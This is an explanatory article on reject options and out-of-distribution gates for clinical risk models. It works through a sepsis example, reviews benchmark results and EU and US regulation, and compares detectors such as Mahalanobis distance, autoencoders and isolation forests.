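# Reject options and out-of-distribution gating in clinical risk prediction models

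## What a gate does and why a risk model needs one

A clinical risk model uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as sepsis within the next few hours or death within thirty days. Developers fit the model to the records of past patients, and its probabilities are reliable for new patients only to the extent that they resemble those past patients. A reject option is any mechanism that lets the system withhold a prediction. One kind, the out-of-distribution gate, is a separate detector that checks each patient before anyone uses the risk model's output and blocks the prediction if the patient appears too different from the training data. The statistics of rejection date back to the 1950s and machines that read printed numerals, but medicine adopted the idea much later.

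### One patient, one number

Suppose a hospital runs a model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, with three inputs: heart rate, age and blood lactate, which tends to rise in severe illness. The model is a logistic regression. It adds up a weighted score and converts the score into a probability. With coefficients invented for this example:

score = −4 + 0.03 × (heart rate − 80) + 0.5 × (lactate − 1) + 0.02 × (age − 60)

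probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A 70-year-old with a heart rate of 120 and a lactate of 3 mmol/L gets a score of −4 + 1.2 + 1.0 + 0.2 = −1.6, which corresponds to a probability of 17%. The hospital's alert threshold is 15%, so a nurse receives a page and a doctor examines the patient. Blood cultures and antibiotics may follow.

For a six-month-old infant with a heart rate of 140 and a lactate of 1.5, the same formula gives a score of −3.14 and a probability of 4%, so no alert goes out. Nothing in that output shows that the developers used only adult records or that a heart rate of 140 is ordinary at that age. If a new laboratory reports lactate in mg/dL, the 70-year-old's 3 mmol/L is entered as 27, and the probability rises above 99.9%.

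A simple risk formula returns a value for any set of numbers entered, and so do more elaborate models. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that a standard model always returns a prediction, even for an example highly dissimilar to its training data.

### Unfamiliar patients and shifted populations

A case is in-distribution if it could plausibly have come from the population behind the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it could not. For a model built on adult ward patients, the 70-year-old is in-distribution and the infant is OOD. OOD cases also differ in how far they fall outside that population. The lactate of 27 is far OOD, and a simple range check would catch it. A 15-year-old on an adult ward is near OOD. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) notes in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that cases close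 to the boundary are the difficult ones because a detector easily confuses them with in-distribution data.

Those terms describe single patients, while shift describes a population. In covariate shift, the mix of patients or inputs changes but the link from inputs to outcome stays the same. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) gives the example of a model moved to a hospital where many inputs have different typical ranges. A hospital that opens a geriatric unit would also see covariate shift, because the average age rises but an 80-year-old with a given heart rate and lactate has the same risk as before. If the training data included plenty of 80-year-olds, each of these patients is still in-distribution, and a gate has no reason to reject them.

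Concept shift is a change in the link between the inputs and the outcome. If the hospital starts giving antibiotics earlier, patients with a lactate of 3 may develop sepsis less often than the training patients did, and the model's 17% becomes too high. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a cough with cold-like symptoms, which pointed to something different during the COVID-19 pandemic than it does now. (The lecture notes call this "label shift", but it is concept shift by the definition above because the symptoms are the same and their meaning has changed.) A gate that examines only the inputs cannot detect concept shift, because a new patient with a lactate of 3 looks the same as the training patients with that lactate. Detecting the change requires outcome data.

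### Two reasons to withhold a prediction

Another 70-year-old has a heart rate of 130 and a lactate of 5.6, which gives a score of exactly 0 and a probability of 50%. If the training data contain hundreds of patients like this one and half of them developed sepsis, then 50% is the right answer, and collecting data on more such patients will not move it toward 0% or 100%. The infant's probability of 4% looks more confident, but no patient in the training data supports it.

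Withholding the 70-year-old's prediction would be ambiguity rejection, because the patient resembles the training data but the predicted probability doesn't clearly favor either outcome. Withholding the infant's would be novelty rejection, because the infant is unlike the training data, whatever the predicted probability. A rule that withholds predictions near 50% would withhold the 70-year-old's and release the infant's, which is the opposite of what a gate should do.

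Hendrickx and colleagues ground the distinction in a standard decomposition of a model's expected squared error for a patient with inputs x:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the spread of outcomes among patients with identical inputs. Bias is the gap between the true relationship and the model's average prediction across all the training sets the developers might have drawn. For example, a straight-line model of a curved relationship is biased. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one such training set to another. The survey classifies high noise or high bias as ambiguity and high variance as novelty. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) differ slightly in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, reserving ambiguity rejection for irreducible noise and treating a badly chosen model as a separate problem.

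The sepsis formula shows why predictions have higher variance for patients unlike those in the training data. If a different sample of adults had put the age coefficient at 0 instead of 0.02, with everything else unchanged, the first 70-year-old's predicted risk would fall from 17% to 14%, while the infant's would triple from 4% to 12%. Training ages cluster around 60, so a small change in slope has little effect on predictions near that age and a large effect at age zero.

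Kompa and colleagues drew 1,000 resampled datasets from a public heart-disease collection, fitted a logistic regression to each, and compared the spread of predicted risks for two patients. The mean risks were similar, at 55% and 65%, but the standard deviations were 7.6 and 15.3 percentage points. One estimate was about twice as unstable as the other, and a clinician who saw only the means could not have told which.

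Variance does not reveal every unfamiliar input, though. In any sample of sick adults, a heart rate of 140 will tend to go with illness, so nearly all the refitted models would wrongly agree that 140 raises the infant's risk. Valdenegro-Toro gives an example from outside medicine, in which a neural network trained on handwritten digits received pictures of clothing that it could not classify correctly. Its uncertainty separated the two sets well, with an AUROC of 0.97 (the probability that a random clothing picture scores as more uncertain than a random digit). Even so, some clothing pictures got very low uncertainty and some malformed digits got high uncertainty. Such errors are the main argument for a detector that measures familiarity directly instead of relying on the risk model's own confidence.

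There is also reason to care more about novelty than ambiguity when the output is a probability. A classifier that must answer "sepsis" or "no sepsis" doesn't show that a patient is borderline, so withholding the answer protects the reader. A risk of 50% already shows that uncertainty, and a doctor can act on it. But the infant's 4% doesn't show that the infant is unlike the patients the model was trained on.

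### Predictor, selector and three designs

The usual notation, which Ruggieri and Pugnana set out, is a pair (f, g). The predictor f is the risk model. The selector g takes the value 1 or 0 for each patient x, and the system's output is

f(x) if g(x) = 1, and "reject" if g(x) = 0.

A gate computes g from an OOD score s(x), which is higher the less the patient resembles the training data. The gate sets g(x) = 1 when s(x) is below a threshold and 0 otherwise. For the sepsis model, s could be as crude as the patient's distance from the average training patient.

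Hendrickx and colleagues describe three ways to combine a rejector with a predictor. A separated rejector filters inputs before they reach the predictor and uses nothing from it. A gate is this kind of rejector, and the sepsis model COMPOSER includes one. A dependent rejector examines the predictor's output and, for instance, withholds any prediction whose confidence is too low. It can also be added to an existing model and can handle both ambiguity and novelty, but the quality of its confidence measure limits how well it works. An integrated rejector is a single model with "reject" as one of its possible outputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv's *SelectiveNet* (2019), a neural network with an extra output for rejection, is an example. Training prediction and rejection together can improve both, but a hospital that has licensed a finished risk model cannot add this design without retraining the model.

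The separated design is the practical one for such a hospital. Its staff need the training inputs, or similar data, to fit the gate. They can then attach it to the fixed model and test it alone by checking whether it flags infants and passes adults, without waiting to learn who developed sepsis. Because the gate is fitted without information about the risk model's mistakes, it may reject an unusual patient for whom the prediction was fine, and it will pass a typical patient of a kind the model handles badly.

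In one of the survey's examples, van der Plas and colleagues trained a model on adults to classify stages of sleep. It was right 77.7% of the time on adults and 66.8% on children. They added a separated rejector based on the local outlier factor, a score that compares how sparse the data are around a case with how sparse they are around its neighbours. The rejector rejected the predictions for most of the children. This removed a group with a clearly higher error rate, but if the rejected children were like children in general, about two in three of the withheld predictions were correct.

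### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers summarise what a reject option does. Coverage is the share of cases that receive a prediction. Selective risk is the error rate, or the average loss, among those cases only. In symbols, with E for the average over patients and ℓ for the loss:

coverage = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) × g(X)] / E[g(X)]

Suppose that, without a gate, a sepsis alert would be wrong for 18 of 100 patients, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a case. A gate rejects ten of the 100, including six of those 18.

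| | Prediction given | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Alert decision right | 78 | 4 |
| Alert decision wrong | 12 | 6 |

Coverage is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Selective risk is 12 out of 90, or 13.3%, down from 18%. It fell only because the rejected group had a much higher error rate, 60%. If the gate had rejected ten patients at random, selective risk would have stayed at about 18%. It would have risen to 17 out of 90, or 18.9%, if only one of the ten rejected predictions had been wrong. A gate can be very good at finding unusual patients and still raise selective risk in this way.

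The same arithmetic works with a loss computed from the predicted probability. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, with the outcome coded 1 or 0. The borderline patient at 50% contributes 0.25 whatever the outcome. The infant at 4% contributes 0.002 if well and 0.92 if septic. If the 100 patients average 0.12 and the ten rejected ones average 0.30, the remaining 90 average (12 − 3) / 90 = 0.10.

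Hendrickx and colleagues call the four correct predictions that were withheld "false rejects". A gate's false rejection rate is instead the share of in-distribution patients it rejects, whether or not their predictions were right. If 95 of the 100 patients were in-distribution and the ten rejected patients included five of them, the rate would be 5 out of 95, or 5.3%.

### From cheques to patients

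The reject option began with C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, who in 1957 studied machines that read numerals and symbols printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn print made some characters ambiguous. One safeguard in Chow's 1957 paper rejects a character when the second-best match is too close to the best. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow examined how many errors a system avoids for each case it rejects, under a rule that rejects when the most probable answer is not probable enough. Rejected characters went to a second scan or to a person. Chow observed that rejecting one more character seldom prevents one more error, because the machine would have read some of the rejected characters correctly. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

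Chow's theory covers only ambiguity. It assumes that every input is a character from a known list, distorted by noise with known statistics, so it does not cover symbols from outside the list. Novelty rejection came later, and the earliest work on it that Hendrickx and colleagues cite is from 1985.

In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener framed the subject in terms of modern learning theory, using the curve that plots selective risk against coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv extended the approach to neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Their method takes a trained classifier and a target error rate, and builds a selector that keeps selective risk under the target with high probability. The guarantee applies to new cases drawn from the same distribution as the data used to build the selector. That assumption fails for an OOD patient, so a bound of this type cannot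 replace a gate.

In January 2021 Kompa and colleagues argued to a medical readership that medical models should be able to answer "I don't know", as a physician does when asking a colleague about an odd case, and that a patient whose data the training set does not represent should trigger high uncertainty. They noted that four of the most widely cited medical machine-learning models published since 2016 had no mechanism for abstaining. Their article reviews methods and gives one small worked example, the two heart-disease patients, but does not test whether abstention improves care.

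## Deciding which patients count as outside the model's scope

Before anyone trains a detector, someone who knows both the model and the patients has to write down the model's scope: which patients it is for, which measurements it needs and how recent they must be, and what kind of care those patients receive. Training data alone can't determine which patients a gate should reject. A detector fitted to that data will react to any difference, including a new ward code or a changed rounding convention, and many such differences don't affect whether a prediction is right.

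For the sepsis model, the scope might be patients aged 18 or over on a general ward, with a heart rate between 20 and 250 and a lactate between 0.2 and 20 mmol/L, both measured in the past 12 hours, and treated under the antibiotic protocol in force when the developers collected their data. A programmer could quickly code most of these criteria. Excluded patients can also serve as test cases for a learned detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021) does this with intensive care records from Amsterdam, using eligibility criteria to define the unfamiliar groups.

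Unfamiliar cases come mainly from data errors, missing measurements, patient groups absent from the training data, and changes in care. Fixed rules handle some of these better than a learned detector does, but neither handles all of them.

### Data errors

A fixed rule works well for catching errors that produce impossible or nearly impossible values. The lactate of 27 in the earlier example exceeds a limit of 20, and whoever receives the rejection knows which value to correct. The limits have to be loose because the sickest patients can have genuinely extreme values. A true lactate of 22 is rare but possible, so a value over the limit should prompt a repeat test and a call to a doctor.

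Range checks miss errors that produce plausible values. A lactate in mg/dL is about nine times the same lactate in mmol/L, so a model expecting mmol/L can read a healthy 1.0 as 9. For a 70-year-old with a heart rate of 80, this error raises the sepsis model's probability from 2% to 55%. A learned detector is more likely to catch it because it can score the combination of values, and a lactate of 9 rarely occurs with a heart rate of 80. The score still can't confirm an error in a single patient, since a few real patients have exactly those values. A ninefold rise in the laboratory's average lactate over a day is much stronger evidence, and a simple rule can detect it.

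### Missing measurements

Most risk models need a number in every field, and software often fills a gap with the training average. Any detector that runs afterwards then receives a record that looks complete. Take a crude OOD score, the squared distance from the average training patient:

s(x) = Σ ((value − training mean) / training standard deviation)²

The sum is over the three inputs. Suppose the training adults have a mean heart rate of 95 (SD 20), a mean lactate of 2.0 (SD 1.5) and a mean age of 60 (SD 15).

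| Record | Heart rate | Lactate | Age | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sick adult | 120 | 6.5 | 70 | 11.0 |
| Same adult, lactate never measured | 120 | 2.0 (filled in) | 70 | 2.0 |
| Empty record | 95 (filled in) | 2.0 (filled in) | 60 (filled in) | 0 |
| Healthy 15-year-old | 90 | 1.0 | 15 | 9.5 |

With the true lactate of 6.5, the sick adult's predicted probability of sepsis is 54%. If nobody measures lactate, the filled-in value of 2.0 lowers the prediction to 11%, below the 15% alert threshold. The OOD score also falls, so the gate is less likely to reject this patient. An empty record gets a score of 0, which is lower than any real patient's score.

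The remedy is to require a minimum set of measurements and check for them before the software fills in missing values. This is a fixed rule, and staff can see from a rejection which test to order. A learned detector can also pick up unusual patterns of missing data if developers give it a yes/no flag for whether each measurement was taken. But the flags also depend on testing practice. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they suspect serious illness, so its absence carries information about the patient, and if the hospital starts testing everyone, the flags change even though the patients haven't. Outdated values are a milder form of missing data, and the sepsis model COMPOSER handles them by giving a measurement less weight as it ages.

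### Patient groups absent from the training data

If staff can name an out-of-scope group and the record identifies its members, a fixed rule is better than a detector. In the table, the 15-year-old is out of scope and scores 9.5, while the very sick adult is in scope and scores 11.0. Any threshold low enough to reject the teenager also rejects the adult, who is the kind of patient the model is meant to find. An age limit of 18 separates the two without error. A better detector would narrow the overlap, but the date of birth already shows who is under 18, so there's no reason to estimate it from heart rate and lactate.

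Rules can also use fields that the risk model ignores. A detector given only heart rate, lactate and age cannot identify patients who are pregnant or have just had cardiac surgery, even when the record includes this information.

Learned detectors are useful for patients whom a list of excluded groups misses. A patient might take a new drug that slows the heart, or have a rare metabolic disease that keeps lactate high. No list covers every such case, and some patients reach the ward before anyone has diagnosed them. A detector can flag the unusual combination of values even when the cause is unknown.

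### Changed care

Some changes in care alter the inputs, and a learned detector can respond when, for example, a new analyser gives slightly higher lactates or a ward begins to admit patients straight from the operating theatre. Other changes affect only the relationship between the inputs and the outcome (pure concept shift), and no gate that examines only the inputs can detect them.

Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 patients with the same inputs a 10% risk of death. Under the old care, this is correct, and about 100 of them would die. A new treatment, which is not one of the model's inputs, then halves the risk, so about 50 die. The inputs and OOD scores stay the same, so the gate still passes the same patients, even though their predicted risk is now twice their true risk.

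Comparing expected with observed deaths reveals the change. Among the first 200 patients after it, the model predicts 20 deaths and about 10 occur, a gap of more than two standard deviations, but by then all 200 have received the wrong prediction. The Brier score would mislead here because it improves, from 0.09 to 0.05. Deaths have become rarer, and low predictions have a smaller average error when fewer patients die. The correct prediction of 5% would have scored 0.0475.

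A fixed rule can exclude patients sooner, provided that people report the change in treatment. If the record shows who received the new treatment, the rule can exclude those patients. If the whole hospital switches on a known date, the rule can exclude all patients from then until someone has checked the model against new outcomes.

### Which differences harm a model

A model can predict well for a group that was absent from its training data, so researchers train models on one group and test them on another to find out which exclusions are worth making.

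*BEDS-Bench* (Avati, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2021) uses two public collections of intensive care records. MIMIC-III covers 46,520 adults and newborns at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The Paediatric Intensive Care database covers nearly 13,000 children at a hospital in Zhejiang, China, between 2010 and 2018. The benchmark divides the patients into adults, newborns and children, the Boston patients by sex, and the Boston adults into five age bands. Within each division, the training groups are the same size. Seven kinds of model use data from the first 24 hours of a stay to predict death in hospital, among other things.

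| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, logistic regression | AUROC, range over seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Adults | 0.71 | 0.65–0.78 |
| Adults | Children | 0.46 | 0.31–0.69 |
| Children | Children | 0.81 | 0.75–0.83 |
| Children | Adults | 0.49 | 0.43–0.50 |
| Men | Men | 0.77 | 0.72–0.82 |
| Men | Women | 0.78 | 0.72–0.82 |
| Ages 15–50 | Ages 15–50 | 0.77 | 0.72–0.78 |
| Ages 15–50 | Over 80 | 0.61 | 0.59–0.67 |

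No model trained on the children ranked the adults better than chance. The sex of the training patients barely affected the ranking or the calibration (the agreement between predicted risks and observed death rates). Logistic regression trained on men had an average calibration gap of 0.177 on men and 0.178 on women. When it was trained on the youngest adults, the gap rose from 0.122 in their own age band to 0.255 among the over-80s.

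Avati and colleagues conclude that if a model works equally well on men and women, its confidence need not be lower for the sex missing from its training data, so a detector that can't tell them apart is not necessarily faulty. For this outcome in these records, excluding women from a model trained on men would have reduced coverage with no benefit. This may not be true for a disease that presents differently in men and women.

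Age is harder to turn into a rule. The AUROC of the model trained on 15-to-50-year-olds falls with each older age band, from 0.77 to 0.76, 0.71, 0.66 and 0.61, with no obvious cutoff. Some of the fall may occur because deaths among the very old are harder for any model to predict, rather than because older patients differ from the training patients.

The comparison between adults and children also mixes age with differences in hospital, country and record system. The Chinese database has 19 types of charted measurement and the Boston one has more than 6,600, so the researchers kept only what they could match. Six of the seven models received mostly yes/no indicators of which codes appeared in the record, so local habits of ordering and recording could shift the inputs as much as physiology does. I'd put little weight on the results for newborns because their death rates can be as low as 0.5%,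 and the AUROC of models trained on adults ranges from 0.12 to 0.95.

Data from the eICU Collaborative Research Database, which pools intensive care records from 208 US hospitals, give little support for defining a model's scope by hospital. If a hospital's patients are out of distribution for a model trained elsewhere, a model also trained on that hospital's data should perform better on them. This advantage does not appear in eICU, whether the split leaves out one hospital at a time or divides patients by their characteristics. Hospitals may differ less than people assume. Alternatively, merging and sampling the records may have removed differences that would matter in live use, in which case eICU is a poor dataset for testing a gate for new hospitals.

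The number of hospitals a model was trained on seems to matter more than whether a patient comes from a new hospital. In multi-centre intensive care data, models trained across many hospitals perform well at new ones, while mortality models developed in a single hospital or region can do poorly elsewhere. The case for limiting a model's scope to its own hospital is therefore stronger for a single-site model, at least until someone has tested it at another.

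### What regulators require

As of December 2026, neither EU law nor US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance requires a gate. Under both, the maker of a risk model should state whom the model is for and what its limits are, which is a large part of a written scope.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include medical devices that use AI and need an outside conformity assessment. The Act defines a system's intended purpose to include the specific context and conditions of use. Under Article 13, the instructions for a high-risk system must describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for specific groups and specifications for the input data. For the sepsis model, the instructions would plausibly cover the age limit, the unit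 for lactate and the minimum set of measurements.

Two other articles affect the hospital. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits and disregard its output in a particular case. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses the system, where it controls the input data, to ensure that those data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. Range checks and completeness rules would help meet that duty. Recital 75 comes closest to describing a gate. It gives, as an example of a safeguard, a mechanism that safely interrupts a system operating outside predetermined boundaries, but a recital only helps to interpret the law and creates no duty.

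None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The duties on devices may also be reduced, because the Commission may limit several of the Act's requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, where existing product law gives equivalent protection. It must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

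Detailed technical standards might eventually cover unfamiliar inputs in more depth. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management.

The EU Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, has applied to new devices since 26 May 2021. It requires a device's instructions to state the intended purpose, the target patients, any contraindications and the limitations of use. It also requires manufacturers to reduce risk first by safe design, then by protective measures such as alarms, and then by warnings. A manufacturer could justify a gate on that basis, but the regulation does not prescribe a particular measure.

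That law is under revision. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* (2026) describes the package the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act altogether.

In the United States, FDA guidance is not binding. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers describe the intended use, patient population, inputs and known limitations. Its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support also recommends that software alert clinicians to missing, corrupted or unexpected input values, so that they can judge the output independently. A system could follow that recommendation by showing a warning next to the prediction, without ever withholding the prediction.

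## Building a detector that scores how unfamiliar a patient is

The crude score in the previous section adds up how far each measurement lies from the training average, so it misses patients whose values are ordinary on their own but rarely occur together. *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (2021) distinguishes these unusual combinations from single extreme values or rare categories. Range checks already catch many single-value anomalies, so the main reason to build a detector is to catch unusual combinations.

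### Mahalanobis distance

Suppose the adults in the training data have a mean systolic blood pressure (the higher number of a reading) of 120 mmHg (SD 20) and a mean diastolic pressure (the lower number) of 70 mmHg (SD 10), with a correlation of 0.8 between the two. Standardising a value means subtracting the mean and dividing by the SD, which puts patient A, at 160/90, at (2, 2) and patient B, at 160/50, at (2, −2). The crude score, which is the sum of the squared standardised values, is 8 for both patients.

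Mahalanobis distance allows for the correlation:

d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the list of training means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how each pair varies together. For two standardised variables with correlation r, this becomes

d² = (x₁² − 2r·x₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − r²)

Patient A scores (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 4.4, and patient B scores (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40. If the training values follow a bivariate normal distribution, 99% of patients score below 9.21. A gate with that cut-off rejects B and passes A, although each of B's values is as ordinary as A's. B's reading may still be genuine, because a leaking aortic valve can produce a reading like 160/50.

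The hospital stores only the mean μ and covariance Σ, not patient records. But the method describes the training data as a single ellipse, so it can miss gaps between groups of patients. Suppose a ward treats trauma patients aged about 25 and hip-fracture patients aged about 80. A 52-year-old is close to the mean age and gets a low unfamiliarity score, even though the model trained on almost nobody that age.

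### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector would catch the 52-year-old, because its score is the distance to the k-th closest training patient:

s(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖

With 1,000 training patients drawn from the blood pressure distribution above, A's tenth-nearest neighbour is about 0.3 units away and B's is about 2. The local outlier factor, the score used in the sleep-staging example, also accounts for how tightly packed those neighbours are, which helps when some groups of patients are much more alike than others.

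The method requires the whole training set at prediction time, and a hospital that licensed its risk model from a company may not have access to it. The search also takes more time and memory as the training set grows.

### Density models

A density model estimates p(x), how concentrated the training data are around a given record, and uses

s(x) = −log p(x)

Under a single normal distribution, a patient's negative log density equals d²/2 plus a constant, where d is the Mahalanobis distance, so both scores rank patients identically. More flexible density models can represent several clusters or curved relationships. Kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every training patient and adds the bumps up, works well with a few variables but gets worse quickly as more are added.

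A normalizing flow is a neural network that applies a reversible transformation T, trained so that the transformed records follow a standard normal distribution. The density of the original record is then

log p(x) = log N(T(x); 0, I) + log |det J(x)|

The first term measures how central the transformed record is. The second corrects for how much T stretches or squeezes the space around x. J is the matrix of T's derivatives. For systolic pressure alone, T could be (x − 120)/20, and the correction would be log(1/20).

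A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses a record into a probability distribution over a few hidden numbers z and then decodes z into a distribution over records. Computing p(x) exactly would require averaging over every possible z, so the score usually relies on a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation is over q(z|x), the encoder's distribution for this record, and is high when the decoder reproduces the record well. The KL term is a penalty that grows as q(z|x) moves away from p(z), the distribution assumed in advance.

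For both designs, the hospital stores only the network's weights. *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data* (2026) removes the fitting step. A single pretrained model takes a set of reference records and a new record and returns a score. In a test on pairs of points from a synthetic mixture of normal distributions, it correctly identified the point with the higher density 78% of the time, against 77% for a mixture model fitted to each dataset. The hospital avoids the training work but must keep the reference records.

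### Autoencoders

An ordinary autoencoder also compresses and rebuilds each record, but without probabilities. Its score is the average squared reconstruction error over the n variables:

s(x) = (1/n) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

Developers assume that a network trained to reconstruct familiar patients' data will reconstruct unfamiliar patients' data badly. For the blood pressure data, the simplest network reduces each patient to one number, the position along the diagonal line on which the two pressures rise together. Patient A lies on that line and has an error of 0. The network reconstructs patient B as (0, 0), which gives an error of (4 + 4)/2 = 4, compared with an average of 0.1 for training patients. In this example, reconstruction error and Mahalanobis distance both rate B as less familiar than A.

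A reading of 520/270, which no living person could have, is at (20, 20), exactly on the line. Its reconstruction error is therefore also 0, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 444. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that linear autoencoders and principal component analysis, the classical method they resemble, can perfectly reconstruct points at any distance from the training data. The paper also constructs a similar failure for a simple non-linear network and reports others in networks trained on small synthetic datasets.

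Yet autoencoders have done fairly well on corrupted hospital data. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, multiplied one randomly chosen measurement at a time by 10 to 10,000, and the autoencoder was among the few methods that didn't get worse as the corruption grew. The two findings are compatible, because multiplying only A's standardised systolic value by ten moves the patient to (20, 2), well off the line. The network rebuilds this as (11, 11), for an error of 81. Tests that corrupt a single measurement don't cover the dangerous cases, where several measurements move together in the direction they usually do. Range checks on the raw values would catch the most extreme of these cases.

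### Isolation forests and one-class methods

An isolation forest scores a patient by how few random cuts separate that patient from everyone else. Each tree takes a random sample of the training data, picks a variable and a cut-point at random, and repeats this within each part until every patient is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. The usual score is

s(x) = 2^(−h̄(x)/c(n))

where h̄(x) is the patient's average depth over all the trees and c(n) is the average depth expected with n patients per tree. With 256 patients, c(n) is about 10.2. An average depth of 10.2 gives a score of 0.5, and an average depth of 5 gives 0.71. The hospital stores the cuts.

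Because every cut falls within the range of the training data, the score stops rising beyond that range. A lactate of 27 and a lactate of 2,700 get the same score if the highest training value was 15. The original method also cuts one variable at a time, which isolates someone like patient B inefficiently. The extended isolation forest cuts along weighted combinations of variables instead. *Outlier detection for mixed-type data* (2023) uses this version for continuous variables, with 500 trees of 256 records each.

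One-class methods draw a boundary around most of the training data. The best known, the one-class support vector machine, has the score

s(x) = ρ − Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

The sum is large when x is close to many of the training patients xᵢ with non-zero weights αᵢ, and a patient is outside the boundary when the sum is below ρ. The boundary depends heavily on γ, and a large value wraps it tightly around individual patients. The hospital has to store the records with non-zero weights, which creates a privacy problem similar to that of nearest neighbours.

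### Membership models

A membership model is a classifier, often a logistic regression, that estimates whether a record came from the development data or from a second dataset. Statisticians use it to measure how much two populations differ, but its predicted probability can also be used to score how unfamiliar each patient is.

That second use can go badly wrong. Suppose the second dataset comes from a hospital where both blood pressures average one SD higher, with the same spread and correlation and the same number of patients. The best logistic regression is then approximately

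log-odds of coming from the second hospital = 0.56x₁ + 0.56x₂ − 0.56

The regression gives patient A an 84% probability of coming from the second hospital and patient B only 36%, so B appears more familiar. A patient in profound shock at 40/30, or (−4, −4), gets less than 1%. By this score, that patient almost certainly matches the development data, although the squared Mahalanobis distance is 17.8. The regression correctly estimates which hospital the patient is more likely to come from, since such a low pressure is even rarer at the second hospital, but its probability doesn't show whether a patient is unlike both populations.

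*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) found the same behaviour in a two-variable simulation, where logistic regression sometimes rated points as more similar the farther they were from the data. The paper recommends autoencoders instead. A membership model also needs the development data for every new comparison, whereas a developer can train an autoencoder once and send it to other hospitals without sending patient records. The simulation tested only linear membership models. A more flexible classifier could draw a curved boundary, but it would still have no examples of patients who are missing from both datasets.

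### Records that mix numbers and categories

Hospital records contain diagnosis codes, admission types and yes/no flags alongside the measurements. *Factor Analysis of Mixed Data for Anomaly Detection* (2020) and *Moment-Based Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Mixed Data* (2026) both describe converting categories to numbers and then running a general-purpose detector as common practice. One-hot encoding converts them by giving each category its own column of zeros and ones.

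If one training patient in 1,000 has a certain diagnosis, the column for that diagnosis has a mean of 0.001 and an SD of 0.032. A new patient who has it is 31.6 SDs from the mean, which adds 999 to the crude score. The gate would reject every such patient, however well the risk model predicts for them.

A code that never appeared in training can instead lower a patient's score, because many encoders represent an unknown code as zeros in every column. With ten equally common codes, each known code adds 10 to the crude score and an unknown one adds only 1.1, so the most unfamiliar category gets the lowest score. A fixed rule that rejects unknown codes or flags them for review before encoding is more dependable here than any detector.

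| Detector | What the hospital keeps | Trouble with mixed records |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Means and covariance matrix | Rare codes get enormous distances |
| Nearest neighbours | All training records | The result depends on how much a differing category counts against a numerical difference |
| Normalizing flow | Network weights | A smooth density fits yes/no columns badly |
| VAE | Network weights | Each type of column needs its own distribution |
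| Autoencoder | Network weights | One wrong code barely changes an average over hundreds of columns |
| Isolation forest | The cuts in each tree | Scores depend on how the trees divide categories |
| One-class support vector machine | Some training records | Same weighting problem as nearest neighbours |
| Membership model | Coefficients, plus both datasets for refitting | A purely local code can separate the datasets perfectly |

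Nearest-neighbour detectors often use Gower's distance, which counts a differing category as 1 and a numerical difference as a fraction of the variable's range. van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased mixed variables distance*, simulated 500 values from a normal distribution and found that two of them differed by 0.19 of the range on average. One differing category therefore counts about as much as five typical numerical differences. They divide each variable's contribution by its average so that all variables count equally overall. This doesn't solve the problem of rare categories. If 1% of patients have a flag, the average difference between two patients is about 0.02, so after the division the flag alone puts a patient who has it about 50 units from almost everyone else.

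A flow can raise its training likelihood without limit by concentrating density on the exact values 0 and 1, and this can outweigh what it has learned about the measurements. Developers of image models avoid this by adding a little noise to whole-number pixel values, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* points out that this does not work for categories with no natural order. The HI-VAE, a VAE for mixed data, gives each column a suitable distribution. This approach is right in principle, but the HI-VAE scored close to chance in several of the intensive care tests in *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023).

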